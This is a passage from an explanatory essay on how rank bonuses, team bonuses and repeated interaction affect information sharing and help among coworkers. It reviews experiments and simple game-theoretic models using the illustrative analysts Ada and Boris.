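Players who withheld information in the Sales Game did so deliberately, because they had to answer yes or no for each colleague before they could go on. When the researcher asked players at the end how a friend should play, those with the bonus were more likely to mention sharing. Among the players who mentioned it, those with the bonus had 4.7 times the odds of recommending some limit on it. Players with the bonus reported no more hostility or anxiety than the others, so it is unlikely that they felt threatened. They may have expected their colleagues to withhold, or taken the bonus as a sign that the organisers wanted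 them to compete. The results are consistent with both explanations.

### After the competition is over

A tournament might also affect how people treat each other after it ends. In *The effect of using competition to induce employee effort on employee cooperation*, Reichert and Sohn (2023) had people compete in one task and then decide how much to cooperate with their former competitors in another. Cooperating did not affect their own earnings or standing, so the earlier contest gave them no financial reason to refuse.

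People who had competed cooperated less, whether they had competed for money or only for a place in an unpaid public ranking. Reichert and Sohn attribute the drop to the psychological pressure of competing. It came entirely from low performers, while high performers cooperated as much as they would have without the contest. A firm therefore loses little if its low performers know little that others need, but in Ada and Boris's case the worse analyst might be the only one who has spoken to the customer.

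The article on the Sales Game describes two experiments by other researchers, with mixed results. Berger and colleagues (2019) had people solve a maze and found that those told how they had done compared with others were less likely to share the solution with a newcomer from outside their group. Heursen (2023) gave groups a general-knowledge test. Some groups were ranked, and others were ranked with a bonus for the best player. In a second test, with no ranking or bonus, players could pay a small fee to broadcast an answer to the others. Earlier competition made no difference to how often they did so.

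Different payoffs may explain the disagreement. In Heursen's experiment, a correct broadcast earned every player, including the sender, 25 times the fee. Reichert and Sohn's participants had nothing to gain from cooperating. After a contest, people may be less willing to do each other favours but still accept a profitable exchange.

### Hidden profiles

People who are free to talk can unintentionally fail to share information. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a decision task in which a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold. Stasser and Titus introduced the method in 1985.

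Suppose that Ada, Boris and a third analyst, Clara, have to recommend one of two shipping companies, East or West. East has three points in its favour, and all three analysts know all of them. West has six, but each analyst knows a different two. Each therefore knows three reasons to choose East and two to choose West, and comes to the meeting favouring East. West is the better choice, but none of them can know this alone.

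Stasser and Titus explained why discussion often fails to reveal the better option even when nobody hides anything. If each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, a fact known to all n members comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and a fact known to only one comes up with probability p. If p is 20%, each point for East has about a 49% chance of coming up, and each point for West has a 20% chance. After the meeting, Ada knows her own two points for West and on average 0.8 of the other four, or 2.8 in all. She still knows three for East, so the group will probably choose East.

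In a 2012 meta-analysis of hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose members held different facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

Pay could change the result by changing p. If the analysts tried harder to mention what they knew, so that p rose to 40%, Ada would know an average of 3.6 points for West after the meeting, and West would look better. But a higher p also makes the shared facts come up more often, so much of the extra talk would repeat what everyone had already heard. Even with a shared reward, Ada would still have to work out which of her facts the others lack. Many of Ravenscroft's students apparently did not realize that their knowledge was unusual.

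### Forgetting to mention a fact and hiding it

Groups tend to discuss common knowledge under any pay scheme, so a low rate of sharing in a tournament does not by itself prove that anyone is hiding something. A better test is to see which facts people leave out. People who talk less in general should mention fewer facts of both kinds, common and private, whereas people who withhold strategically should keep discussing what everyone knows, which doesn't hurt their chances of winning, and keep quiet about what only they know.

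Toma and Butera (2009) found the second pattern in three-person groups working on a hidden profile. Members with competitive goals mentioned fewer of the facts that only they held than members with cooperative goals, but the difference for facts that everyone held was not significant. The competitive groups also made worse decisions, mainly because their members were more reluctant to give up the option they had preferred at the start, rather than because they withheld facts. Hearing a colleague's fact is not enough if one suspects the colleague's motives, and a second experiment by Toma and Butera linked the competitive members' behaviour to mistrust.

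According to the article on the Sales Game, Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) found that people shared about the same total amount of information under cooperative, competitive and individual incentives, but were more likely to share the important facts under cooperative ones. They also found that self-interested members concealed important private information and sometimes falsified it.

In their experiment, competitive and individual incentives produced the same amount of sharing of important facts, which suggests that cooperative incentives encouraged sharing and competitive ones did not discourage it. In the Sales Game, however, adding a prize for rank to individual pay reduced sharing. The article on the game criticises earlier researchers for comparing only cooperation with competition, because that comparison cannot show which of the two is responsible for a difference. Ravenscroft's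 experiment and Berg and colleagues' database game have the same limitation.

The two results may both be right, because the amount people share under individual pay differs. In the Sales Game, players on individual pay already shared almost everything, since each could get something useful in return, so a prize for rank could only reduce sharing. If people on individual pay have little to gain from speaking, they may already be withholding their important facts, so competition can reduce sharing only slightly.

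### Goals set by instructions and by pay

A researcher can make people compete by paying the winner more or by asking them to outdo each other. Psychologists often use instructions, as Toma and Butera did, because they are testing a theory about people's goals. The theory, which goes back to Morton Deutsch in 1949, holds that people compete when one person's success makes another's less likely. Money is one way to create goals that conflict like this.

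Experiments that instruct participants to compete show what people do once they want to win. Participants know which facts give them an advantage and withhold them. But an instruction to compete sets no prize spread, so the results cannot show how large a prize would make people withhold information, or how much a firm would have to offer to make them share it again. Participants may also withhold facts only because they think the researcher wants them to.

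Experiments with pay are closer to the choice that a firm faces, but a tournament in them partly acts as an instruction to compete. Reichert and Sohn found that an unpaid ranking reduced later cooperation, as a cash tournament did. In the Sales Game, a bonus worth 15 cents on average reduced sharing even though withholding lowered the players' expected earnings. Financial incentives cannot explain either result. Announcing a ranking seems to make people see their colleagues as rivals, and many act accordingly.

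In the Sales Game, players withheld information even when the prize was a few cents. According to the tournament model, they would have given up almost nothing by sharing. This weakens the case for encouraging sharing with a smaller prize spread, which is Lazear's remedy for sabotage. A firm that keeps a small prize for the best performer, believing that nobody will change their behaviour for so little, may lose some sharing and gain little extra effort.

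## Combining rank bonuses with team bonuses

Many firms pay for rank and for team results at the same time. Majerczyk, Sheremeta and Tian (2019), in *Adding Tournament to Tournament*, cite the internal auditors at Ameritech, an American telephone company, who earned money both for their rank within their team and for their team's rank among other teams. They also cite a survey in which 525 of 1,780 American factories combined group and individual performance measures, though the individual measures need not have been rankings. Uhlmann and Barnes call such mixtures intuitively appealing but warn that people tend to favour their own reward when it conflicts with the team's. Whether a self-interested person would do so depends on the size of each bonus.

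### The condition for sharing

Suppose Ada and Boris write separate reports, and count output in pounds, so that a unit is worth 1. Each receives a share s of their joint output, and the one with the higher output also wins a prize. Let the loser's prize be zero, so that the spread is simply W, and write g for the density of the luck difference at zero. If Ada tells Boris a fact that adds b to his output, her share of the joint output rises by s · b. Her expected prize falls by about W · g · b, as it did under pure rank pay, and telling him costs her k. She therefore shares the fact when

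s − W · g > k/b.

An extra unit of a worker's own output raises both her team bonus and her chance of winning the prize, so her incentive to work is s + W · g, where s is her team share, W is the prize, and g is the increase in her chance of winning. A larger team share strengthens her incentives to work and to share information, while a larger prize strengthens her incentive to work and weakens her incentive to share information by the same amount.

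Let s = 0.5, g = 0.01, b = 10 and k = 1. With a spread of 20, Ada gains 5 by telling Boris and loses 3 (2 in prize money and 1 in time), so she tells him. With a spread of 45, she would still gain 5 but would lose 5.5, so she keeps quiet. Her gain and loss are equal at a spread of 40, so she switches there.

To see how the prize affects the pair's total gain, suppose that effort μ costs μ²/20, so the efficient effort is 10, and that Boris has an equally useful fact for Ada. Each gives up half the prize in fixed pay to fund it. The pair's total gain is their output minus the costs of working and telling.

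| Prize spread | Effort of each | Ada's gain from telling | Ada's cost of telling | Do they share? | Pair's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Yes | 25.5 |
| 20 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Yes | 27.1 |
| Just under 40 | 9 | 5 | Just under 5 | Yes | 27.9 |
| 45 | 9.5 | 5 | 5.5 | No | 10.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 6 | No | 10.0 |

The best spread is just under 40. Raising it from zero to that point adds 2.4 to the pair's total. Raising it to 50 would add only another 0.1 through harder work but would lose 18 because neither of them would share their private information.

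Real colleagues know many facts of differing value, so the loss is more gradual than the table suggests. Without a prize, Ada tells Boris any fact worth more than twice what it costs her to tell. With a spread of 20, the fact has to be worth more than 3.3 times that cost, and with a spread of 40, more than ten times.

### Why full effort leaves no reason to share

Ada's incentive to work and her incentive to share add up to 2s whatever the prize, so a prize can only move incentive from one to the other. If the pair divides everything they produce, s is one half and the two incentives add up to 1. But Ada will work efficiently only if her incentive to work is 1, and she will tell Boris every fact worth telling only if her incentive to share is also 1.

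Larger teams have the same problem. Under budget balance, one more unit of Boris's output raises the members' total pay by exactly one unit. He works efficiently only if he expects to receive that whole unit himself, which leaves nothing on average for his colleagues. If all members have the same pay rule, a mix of rank and team bonuses strong enough to produce efficient effort therefore gives Ada no gain from helping him. She then withholds any fact that takes her time to explain.

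Holmstrom's remedy of dropping budget balance also works here. The bank could charge Ada and Boris a fixed fee and pay each of them the full value of their joint output, with no prize. Each would work 10, and Ada would gain 10 by telling Boris her fact. But the bank would pay two pounds for every extra pound the pair produced, so it would do best when they produced little.

### Help under a team bonus and a rank bonus

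Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019), in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*, tested a model with the same trade-off. They put 108 students into teams of three and analysed the choices of 107. Each student chose a level of effort, from 0 to 40, and a level of help, from −40 to 40. Effort raised the student's own output, while help raised the output of both teammates. Negative help, or sabotage, lowered the teammates' output. Each student's output also included a random number between −30 and 30.

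Every member earned a team bonus of 0, 50 or 100 points per unit of the team's output, depending on the treatment, and the member with the highest output won a rank bonus of up to 12,000 points. A thousand points were worth €1. After more than an hour of practice calculations, each student chose effort and help once for each of five sizes of rank bonus. A random draw decided which size counted.

A unit of help adds two units to the team's output and lowers the helper's chance of winning by 1/60. Self-interested students should therefore help when the rank bonus is less than 120 times the team bonus and sabotage when it is more. The table shows average help, with the prediction in brackets.

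| Rank bonus | No team bonus | Team bonus of 50 | Team bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 (0) | 6.0 (6) | 10.8 (12) |
| 3,000 | −3.8 (−3) | 3.7 (3) | 10.1 (9) |
| 6,000 | −5.0 (−6) | 1.5 (0) | 5.6 (6) |
| 9,000 | −6.0 (−9) | 0.6 (−3) | 1.6 (3) |
| 12,000 | −9.5 (−12) | 0.0 (−6) | 0.0 (0) |

The predictions were accurate, except that students were reluctant to sabotage teammates when they also had a team bonus. Without a team bonus, 63% of the students sabotaged at least once and never helped. That share fell to 22% with a team bonus of 50 and to 8% with one of 100.

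Effort increased with both bonuses and was usually higher than predicted, but the extra effort did not make up for the lost help. With a team bonus of 100, the largest rank bonus raised average effort from 17.1 to 28.9 and reduced help from 10.8 to zero. Because each unit of help reached two people, the average student's contribution to team output fell from 38.7 to 28.9.

Danilov and colleagues recommend combining rank bonuses with at least a small team bonus, partly because help did not differ significantly between team bonuses of 50 and 100. But when the rank bonus was 6,000 or less, average help was four to six units higher with the larger team bonus, close to the predicted six. The gap closed only at the largest rank bonuses, because students with the smaller team bonus, though not helping, sabotaged less than predicted.

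### Teams of unequal ability

The students in Cologne all had the same ability and decided only once. In *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?*, Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues (2024) studied 264 people in 66 teams of four that stayed together for 24 rounds. They assigned each person high or low ability, and a unit of effort or help produced twice as much when it went into a high-ability member's work. They had in mind teams like those in law firms, where a junior lawyer who takes over routine work frees a senior one for harder tasks.

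In every round, each member received a quarter of the team's output. The first eight rounds had no rank bonus. In the next two blocks of eight rounds, one member also won a bonus, which was 100 tokens (€6) in one block and 500 tokens (€30) in the other. The researchers varied which size came first. A member's chance of winning equalled their share of the team's output. Members could help or sabotage each teammate separately.

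In the model, the rank bonus does not affect the team's output. When Boris's output rises, his chance of winning rises by as much as his three colleagues' combined chances fall. The bonus therefore encourages him to work on his own output as much as it discourages them from helping him. Effort and help are equally burdensome, so his extra work exactly replaces the help he loses.

| Team | Predicted output | No rank bonus | Bonus of 100 | Bonus of 500 |
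|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four low-ability | 156 | 197 | 144 | 187 |
| One high, three low | 273 | 285 | 201 | 221 |
| Two high, two low | 391 | 468 | 364 | 414 |
| Three high, one low | 508 | 466 | 410 | 394 |
| Four high-ability | 625 | 605 | 483 | 578 |

On average, every kind of team produced the most without a rank bonus. The bonus of 100 significantly reduced output in teams with at least two high-ability members, and the bonus of 500 did not significantly change output in any kind of team. In teams of four low-ability members, the bonus of 100 raised effort from 24 to 33, about half the predicted increase, while average help to each teammate fell from 8.3 to 0.7. The bonus of 500 raised effort to 58, far below the predicted 104, but members also sabotaged each other much less than predicted (5.5 units per teammate instead of 21.5).

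A weakness of the comparison with no bonus is that the rounds without a bonus always came first. Dutcher and colleagues chose this order to imitate a firm that introduces a bonus. People often contribute less as such games go on, which could make the bonus look worse than it was. The statistical analysis allows for a steady trend over the rounds, but not for a sharp drop after the early ones.

Dutcher and colleagues also asked how a manager should divide four high-ability and four low-ability workers into two teams. The model predicts the same total output, 781, for every division. In the experiment, two balanced teams produced 937 without a rank bonus, compared with 803 when the manager separated the two types and 751 when one team had three high-ability members and the other had one. The balanced teams also had the highest averages with a rank bonus, but their lead over the separated teams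 was no longer significant.

### How partners divide their team's pay

*Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2022) kept the rate of team pay fixed and varied how partners divided it. The researchers paired 248 students at Zhejiang University, who dragged sliders on a screen to the exact midpoint. Each pair's earnings were split equally, split in proportion to each partner's output, or given entirely to the partner who did more. The researchers also set a threshold for 75 of the 124 pairs, roughly what the two had produced together in a trial round, and paid them nothing for that stage if they missed it.

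Without a threshold, pairs averaged 88.7 sliders under equal division, 86.6 under proportional division and 76.6 when the winner took all. With a threshold, the averages were 83.0, 81.6 and 78.1. The difference between equal division and winner-takes-all was significant only without the threshold, and the less able partners accounted for it. Freeman and colleagues suggest that the less able worked harder under equal division to avoid the guilt of letting a partner down. Everyone knew their partner's trial score, so the less able may also have seen little point in competing for a prize they expected to lose.

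The partners then had four minutes to chat and choose a scheme for the final stage. All but two of the pairs that had started with winner-takes-all abandoned it, mostly for proportional division. In 11 pairs, the abler partner used the chat to explain how to do the task better. Ten of these pairs had a threshold, so teaching occurred in 13% of pairs with a threshold and 2% of pairs without one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the gap fits the condition for sharing, because a partner who needs the other's output to be paid at all has a large stake in that output, however the two divide the money.

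Nine of the 11 teaching pairs chose proportional division for the final stage. The more able partners who taught were evidently willing to improve a colleague's work but not to split the proceeds equally.

### How help differs from information

Apart from these few chats, the three experiments contain no information to share. Help in the Danilov and Dutcher experiments stands in for sharing information, because both require the giver to give something up, raise a colleague's output and lower the giver's rank. The substitution is reasonable for the payoffs but misleading about how much the giver gives up. People give up more with every unit of help, while telling a colleague about a loan takes a few minutes however much the fact is worth. Someone who shares a fact also keeps it, but can't get back an hour spent on a colleague's work.

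A colleague can also benefit from help without trusting the helper, whereas information is useful only if the colleague lacks it, believes it and uses it, and it can be false. The experiments on help therefore leave out the mistrust that a rank bonus can create.

The most important difference between helping and sharing information is that a person who does nothing avoids sabotage but still withholds everything they know. When the rank bonus was large in these experiments, the students' dislike of sabotage protected output by keeping help near zero instead of letting it fall below. That dislike would not lead people to share information.

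### Outcome, help and knowledge links

*Incentives That Induce Task-Related Effort, Helping, and Knowledge Sharing in Workgroups* (Siemsen, Balasubramanian and Roth, 2007) separates help from information by distinguishing three links between jobs. With an outcome link, one person's result affects another's, as on an assembly line. With a help link, people can put effort into each other's tasks, as when sales representatives cover each other's territories. With a knowledge link, one person can teach another something useful for the job, as when an experienced worker passes on tricks of the trade.

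Siemsen and colleagues find that knowledge sharing needs both group and individual incentives. According to a Boise State University summary of the article, this is because group pay gives the person sharing knowledge a stake in the colleague's improvement, and individual pay gives the colleague a reason to use that knowledge.

The argument applies more to methods than to facts that add a fixed amount to a colleague's output. Suppose Ada can teach Boris a method that makes each unit of his effort produce 1.5 units of output instead of 1, in a team of ten. If the team splits everything equally, Boris keeps a tenth of what he produces and makes little effort, so the method adds only 1.25 to his output, and Ada receives about 0.13 of that. If instead each member keeps half of their own output and divides the other half equally among the nine colleagues, Boris works five times as hard, the method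 adds 6.25, and Ada receives about 0.35. Her gain from teaching him nearly triples, at no extra cost to the bank. In a pair, an equal split already lets Boris keep half, and moving money from shared to individual pay would weaken Ada's reason to teach.

A modest rank bonus could in principle do the same for a large team, because it makes Boris work harder and his output has little effect on Ada's rank. But people shared much less in the Sales Game after the researcher added a tiny rank bonus to individual pay, even though sharing was still profitable. A piece rate is therefore a safer way to add individual incentives.

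Siemsen and colleagues also surveyed employees at an aircraft parts maker, a utility's power station design unit, a food manufacturer and a university's IT department. As the theory implies, group rewards did more to make people feel rewarded for sharing knowledge when individual rewards were also present. Feeling rewarded did more to motivate people who thought their knowledge was useful to their colleague. The survey measured what employees believed and felt, not what they shared, and response rates ranged from 11% to 54% across the workplaces.

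An employer might also rank people by how much they help. Deversi and Spantig (2026), in *Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments*, ran an experiment with 401 employees and 47 managers at a software company. Employees in groups of three divided €10 between themselves and a common account that benefited the whole group. A manager could pay to give a €3 bonus to the largest contributor. When managers had no information about how much employees usually contributed, the bonus raised contributions by 24%.

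A rank bonus thus encouraged cooperation when it was based on cooperation. The company planned to rank its staff by the recognition awards they received from colleagues, which is harder to do well than ranking them by amounts in euros. Boris can give Ada an award for telling him about the debt, but colleagues can't mark her down for withholding a fact they never learn about. Two colleagues could also agree to give each other awards.

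### Contests between teams

A tournament can rank whole teams instead of their members. Suppose Ada and Boris compete as a pair against another pair, and each member of the winning pair gets D more than each member of the losing pair. Let h be the density at zero of the difference in luck between the pairs. One more unit of output is worth D · h to Ada, whether she produces it herself or helps Boris to produce it. The prize therefore encourages effort and sharing equally, and she shares when

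D · h > k/b.

If luck in the earlier example is normally distributed and independent across all four people, h is about 0.007, so a prize difference of about 141 makes D · h equal to 1. Ada then works efficiently, and telling Boris her fact costs her 1 and gains her 10. If the two competed individually under pure rank pay, a prize difference of 100 would make them work just as hard, but Ada would lose 10 by telling him.

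The contest leads analysts to withhold information from the other pair instead of from their partner. Telling someone in the other pair the same fact now costs Ada about 11, including her time. A contest between teams therefore helps when the people who need each other's information are on the same team, and does harm when an analyst on the shipping team knows something that the team covering ports could use.

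When a team divides its prize equally, members may also free ride if the prize is too small. Majerczyk and colleagues tested whether a second contest inside the team would reduce free riding. They put 144 students into teams of three. Each round, every student received 60 points and privately chose how many to contribute to the team. Teammates could chat before each decision. In one treatment, two teams competed for 360 points, which the winners split equally. In another, the winning team split 180 points and one of its members won the other 180. Members who had contributed more had a better chance of winning.

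Students contributed an average of 42.6 points under equal division and 47.2 with the added contest, but the difference between treatments was not significant. Among the students who played both, the added contest raised contributions by 13.5 points (p = 0.02). It also cut the share of zero contributions from 14% to 4%. Majerczyk and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two contests.

Their students had no private information, however, so the contest within teams could reduce free riding without discouraging anyone from sharing. The students also contributed much more under equal division than the 10 points expected of self-interested players, so most of the effort came from the contest between teams. An employer whose staff need each other's information would risk less sharing by adding a contest within teams, for a smaller gain in effort than the contest between teams provides.

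*Predicting Individual Treatment Effects of Large-scale Team Competitions in a Ride-sharing Economy* (2020) reports field evidence from contests between teams of ride-hailing drivers. Drivers who had been further below their team's average before the contest raised their productivity more during it. Teams that drivers had formed themselves gained more than teams that the platform had filled. The researchers recommend mixing drivers so that experienced ones can help the others, but less active drivers may simply have had more room to improve, even without advice.

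### Changing from one scheme to another

Abolishing rank bonuses may not restore the information sharing they reduced. In Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues' *Cooperation, competition, and team performance*, an experiment with 75 four-person teams, competitive rewards made teams faster and cooperative rewards made them more accurate. In Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues' *Cutthroat cooperation* (2006), teams that moved from competitive to cooperative rewards kept behaving like competitive teams. They made faster but less accurate decisions than other cooperative teams and shared less information, which partly explained their lower accuracy.

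Johnson and colleagues argue that teams find it harder to move from competition to cooperation than the other way round. Continuing to withhold information may be rational, because a member who expects teammates to do the same has less to gain from sharing. In a later experiment, *The effects of team role decisions on adaptation to alternative reward structures*, researchers had members discuss their roles in the team. The results supported the prediction that this would help teams adapt.

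Harbring (2010), in *On the Effect of Incentive Schemes on Trust and Trustworthiness*, found that people trusted others more, and expected more trust from them, after working under team pay than after a tournament. They played an investment game, in which one player hands over money that increases on the way and the other decides how much to return. In the database game, too, the group that began with shared rewards later shared more under them, although a general decline over the session could explain that result.

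This makes temporary tournaments riskier than they seem, because if a bank runs a one-year contest and then returns to team pay, Ada and Boris may still withhold what they know for part of the following year.

A firm can instead use both kinds of pay from the start and tie them to different results. Johnson recommends competitive individual pay for speed and team bonuses for accuracy, according to the business psychology publisher Management Resources. A factory, for example, could pay workers a piece rate and give departments a bonus based on returns and rejected goods. At the bank, Ada could earn more for finishing more reports, while she and Boris shared a bonus for the accuracy of their valuations. Telling him about the debt would then raise her bonus and take only a few minutes away from her next report.

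## When individually rewarded people still share

A self-interested contestant can have reason to share information even without a team bonus. The rival may offer something useful in return, or sharing may weaken a stronger competitor. A contestant may also gain by giving the information to the contest's judge.

### Meeting the same rival again

In one round of the database game, the tournament pays Ada $21 if only Boris shares, $10 if both share, $5.25 if neither does and $1 if only she does. Now let δ be the chance, after each round, that they play another. Each threatens to stop sharing for good if the other ever withholds. If both share every time, Ada expects 10/(1 − δ) in total. If she withholds today, she gets 21 now and 5.25 in every later round. She therefore shares when

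10/(1 − δ) ≥ 21 + 5.25δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 11/15.75, or about 0.70. At that chance, the pair can expect to play 3.3 rounds in all. The threat is believable because withholding is the dominant strategy in a single round.

If the chance of another round is 90%, threatening to withhold information for three rounds is enough to cancel the gain from cheating once. Colleagues who sometimes make honest mistakes would do better with this short punishment than with a permanent one, under which a single mistyped entry would end their cooperation.

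Taking turns pays more than sharing every round. If Boris shares both his entries in one round and Ada shares both hers in the next, each averages $11 a round, because the pair still wins $24 but spends $2 on sharing instead of $4. Taking turns is also easier to sustain, because the player who shares gives up only $4.25 that round, earning $1 instead of $5.25, and expects $21 in the next.

| Arrangement | Average pay per round | Chance of another round needed |
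|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | $11 | 27% |
| Both share every round | $10 | 70% |
| Both share, but either could lie | $10 | 72% |
| Both share, but a partner notices withholding only a quarter of the time | $10 | 90% |

Whoever shares first is at a disadvantage, though, and prefers taking turns to sharing every round only if the chance of another round is above 82%. An employer may also dislike turn-taking, because the player who receives both entries always gets the database right, while the sender has to guess and is right a quarter of the time.

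In the third row, Ada can lie while appearing to cooperate. She sends one true entry and one false one, Boris believes both, and she wins for certain and keeps $22. He discovers the lie as soon as he sees that his answer was wrong, so it raises the threshold only slightly.

The last row is closer to office life, where Boris may never learn what Ada withheld. If he notices only a quarter of the times she withholds something, the expected punishment is a quarter as large, and the pair must expect ten rounds together, instead of about three, for sharing to last. Repetition therefore does much more to keep people sharing facts their colleagues know they have than facts nobody suspects they have.

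In theory, individually rewarded people have no reason to share if they know which round is last. Nobody gains by sharing in round 16 of 16, so the threat of losing a partner's help in that round can't motivate sharing in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Participants in the experiment by Berg and colleagues knew when each set of rounds would end but shared anyway, and they sent more to partners who had sent more.

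Ada may share without being generous, because she is unsure how Boris will play. Suppose both have shared up to the next-to-last round, and Ada thinks there is a chance r that Boris will return a favour even in the last one. Sharing now costs her $11 but raises her expected last-round pay by r × $15.75, because she plans to withhold then and would get $21 instead of $5.25 if Boris returns the favour. She shares if r is at least 0.70. Earlier in the set, a smaller chance is enough, because more rounds of cooperation are at stake.

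Experience under another pay scheme can shape these expectations. Berg and colleagues cite an experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) in which people kept cooperating after a switch from team pay to individual pay. In *Incentive Contracts for Teams*, Landeo and Spier (2015) tested the effect of repeated interaction, but on effort under a shared reward rather than information sharing in a tournament. Team members who kept interacting cooperated more, even when the employer gave them a less generous share.

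### Ideas that lead to new ideas

A contestant may also share because the rival can improve on what she tells him. Stein (2008) modelled conversations between competitors this way, and Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019) adapted the model and tested it in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*.

In the model, Ada has an idea and can tell Boris or keep it. If she tells him, he has a chance p of thinking of a new idea that builds on hers. He can then tell her, she may build on his, and so on until someone keeps an idea or fails to have one. Each idea is worth a fraction d of the one before. Pay puts weight 1 − θ on a person's own stock of ideas and weight θ on being ahead of the other. Stein had in mind two rival firms that each have some loyal customers and compete for the rest.

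If Ada keeps her idea, she gains θ times its value from being ahead. If she shares it, she can expect more ideas. The next is worth d times as much as hers and arrives with probability p, the one after that is worth d² times as much and arrives with probability p², and so on. Together, they are worth pd/(1 − pd) times as much as her idea, and they count with weight 1 − θ. She therefore shares when

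(1 − θ) · pd/(1 − pd) ≥ θ,

which simplifies to pd ≥ θ. Lying is no better than silence here. If Ada gives Boris a false idea, he has nothing to build on, so she gets nothing useful back.

The condition can never hold in a pure tournament, where θ is 1, because pd is always below 1. The model applies to people who are paid for their own output and also gain something from being ahead, like the salespeople in the Sales Game. It also requires ideas that a colleague can develop. The date a debt falls due may lead Boris to a further discovery, but often it does not.

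Sharing is not the only equilibrium even when the condition holds. If Ada expects Boris to keep whatever he thinks of, she does better to keep her own idea. How much trust she needs depends on her own chance of having a new idea, p₁, and on his, p₂. She should share if she thinks the chance that he will pass on a new idea is at least

θ / [(1 − θ + d·p₁) · d·p₂].

Ganglmair and colleagues tested this with 100 students, who played fund managers exchanging investment ideas. They set θ at 3/8, d at 3/4, and each player's chance of having a new idea at 50% or 90%. Students met a new partner in every match and, before each decision, estimated how likely that partner was to share a new idea in the next round. The table covers the first decision in each match, and its required-trust column applies the formula to the experiment's settings.

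| Chance of a new idea (decider, partner) | Trust required | Average trust reported | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 43% | 77% | 89% |
| 50%, 90% | 56% | 62% | 81% |
| 90%, 50% | 77% | 49% | 63% |
| 50%, 50% | 100% | 56% | 59% |

Students shared more when sharing was worth more, and matches averaged 5.6 rounds in the first row and 1.4 in the last. But when the partner's chance was low, they shared much more than self-interest explains. In the last row, even a student certain that the partner would reciprocate could only break even by sharing, yet most shared.

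Ganglmair and colleagues tested whether people care more about a partner's ability to return a favour or the partner's intention to do so. Ability was the partner's chance of having a new idea, and intention was the student's estimate of how likely the partner was to share one. Raising the partner's chance by ten percentage points made students 3.5 points more likely to share. When their estimate was ten points higher, they were 5.6 points more likely to share. According to the model, ability should matter more than intention when it is the lower of the two, because the lower one limits what comes back. In the data, intention mattered more at every combination. They conclude that organisations encourage knowledge exchange more by connecting people with reliable colleagues than with brilliant ones.

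The comparison between ability and intention is uneven because the experimenters assigned ability, while each student estimated intention just before deciding, with no reward for accuracy. A student who had already decided to keep an idea may have justified it by reporting little trust. The link between trust and sharing held when the researchers compared each student's decisions across matches, so it does not only reflect differences between trusting and suspicious people. However, the decision to share could still affect reported trust, as well as the reverse.

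Students who sometimes shared and sometimes didn't were 21 percentage points less likely to share at the start of a match with a new partner if an earlier partner had kept an idea to themselves. The comparison is again between matches played by the same student. One secretive analyst can therefore reduce sharing among colleagues who never work with them.

### When one side knows much more

The first step is harder when Ada has more to give away. If she starts with several ideas and Boris with none, telling him everything costs her the whole lead, while the ideas she can expect in return are worth no more than before. With the experiment's settings and a 90% chance of new ideas for both, the model gives these payoffs, as a percentage of what an unlimited stock of ideas would earn without competition:

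| Ideas Ada starts with | If she keeps them | If she shares and both go on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 48 |
| 2 | 44 | 52 |
| 3 | 58 | 54 |

She should share one or two ideas but keep three. Once she has shared, she and the other person are level, so the size of her original lead should no longer matter.

Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026), in *When Goliath Shares with David*, tested both predictions with 118 students in five treatments. When the better-informed player had two ideas, about 79% shared whether the partner had none or one. When the better-informed player had three, 95% shared with a partner who had two ideas, but only 64% with a partner who had none. Players who shared were no more likely to stop later when the gap in ideas had been large.

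The drop came mostly from people who were reluctant to share in general. In the treatment with the largest gap, only 37% of them shared, compared with about 90% of the others. Ganglmair and Holcomb suggest pilot projects and disclosure in phases to make the first move easier. They expect the same difficulty when a firm pairs a senior employee with a junior one.

The researchers ran each treatment in a single session, so differences between groups of students could account for part of the 30-point drop. The model predicts the same behaviour in the three treatments where the gap was one idea, yet the share who told their partner ranged from 80% to 95%, a spread about half the size of the drop. The drop just misses the usual standard of statistical significance on the most cautious of the researchers' tests (p = 0.056).

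### Exchanging information in small steps

Even without new ideas, rivals can trade what they already know if they do it gradually. In *Quid pro quo*, Blume and Park (2022) study two rivals who each want to be first to find an answer but need each other's information to do so. Their example is two journalists trying to identify the factory behind a chemical spill.

Suppose the question at the bank is which customer is about to leave the shipping company. Ada has a list of possible names from reading contracts, and Boris has one from his phone calls. Both know that exactly one name is on both lists. Whoever names the customer first gains 30, and the other loses 10. A wrong name costs 100, so nobody guesses. Each can show the other any name on their own list and prove that it belongs there.

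Suppose Ada and Boris each have a list of two names, and the customer they must identify is the only name on both lists. Ada shows Boris one of her names. Half the time it is also on his list, so he names the customer and wins, and Ada loses 10. Otherwise he says nothing, and Ada infers from his silence that the customer is her other name and wins 30. She therefore gains 10 on average by sharing a name and nothing by keeping quiet. Blume and Park call this reason for sharing the screening motive.

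If Boris has a third name, he can show Ada one of the three, which loses him the race a third of the time. If it is not the answer, Ada is in the same position as before and shows him one of hers. He then wins half the time. Overall, he wins one time in three and expects (30 − 10 − 10)/3, or 3.3. Blume and Park call this the quid pro quo motive, because he shares a name only to get something back. It explains their main condition, that the gain from finding the answer must be at least twice the loss when the rival finds it, since he loses twice for every win on average.

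Longer lists take more steps. With four names each, the exchange can go like this:

| Step | What happens | Who can win now | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada shows one of her four names | Boris | 25% |
| 2 | Boris shows two of his four | Ada | 37.5% |
| 3 | Ada shows two of her remaining three | Boris | 25% |
| 4 | Boris stays silent, so Ada infers the answer | Ada | 12.5% |

Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 10. Boris cooperates at step 2 because he has a one-in-three chance of winning from there, which is worth 3.3, and Ada cooperates at step 3 for the same reason. If either refuses, the other stops too, and both get nothing.

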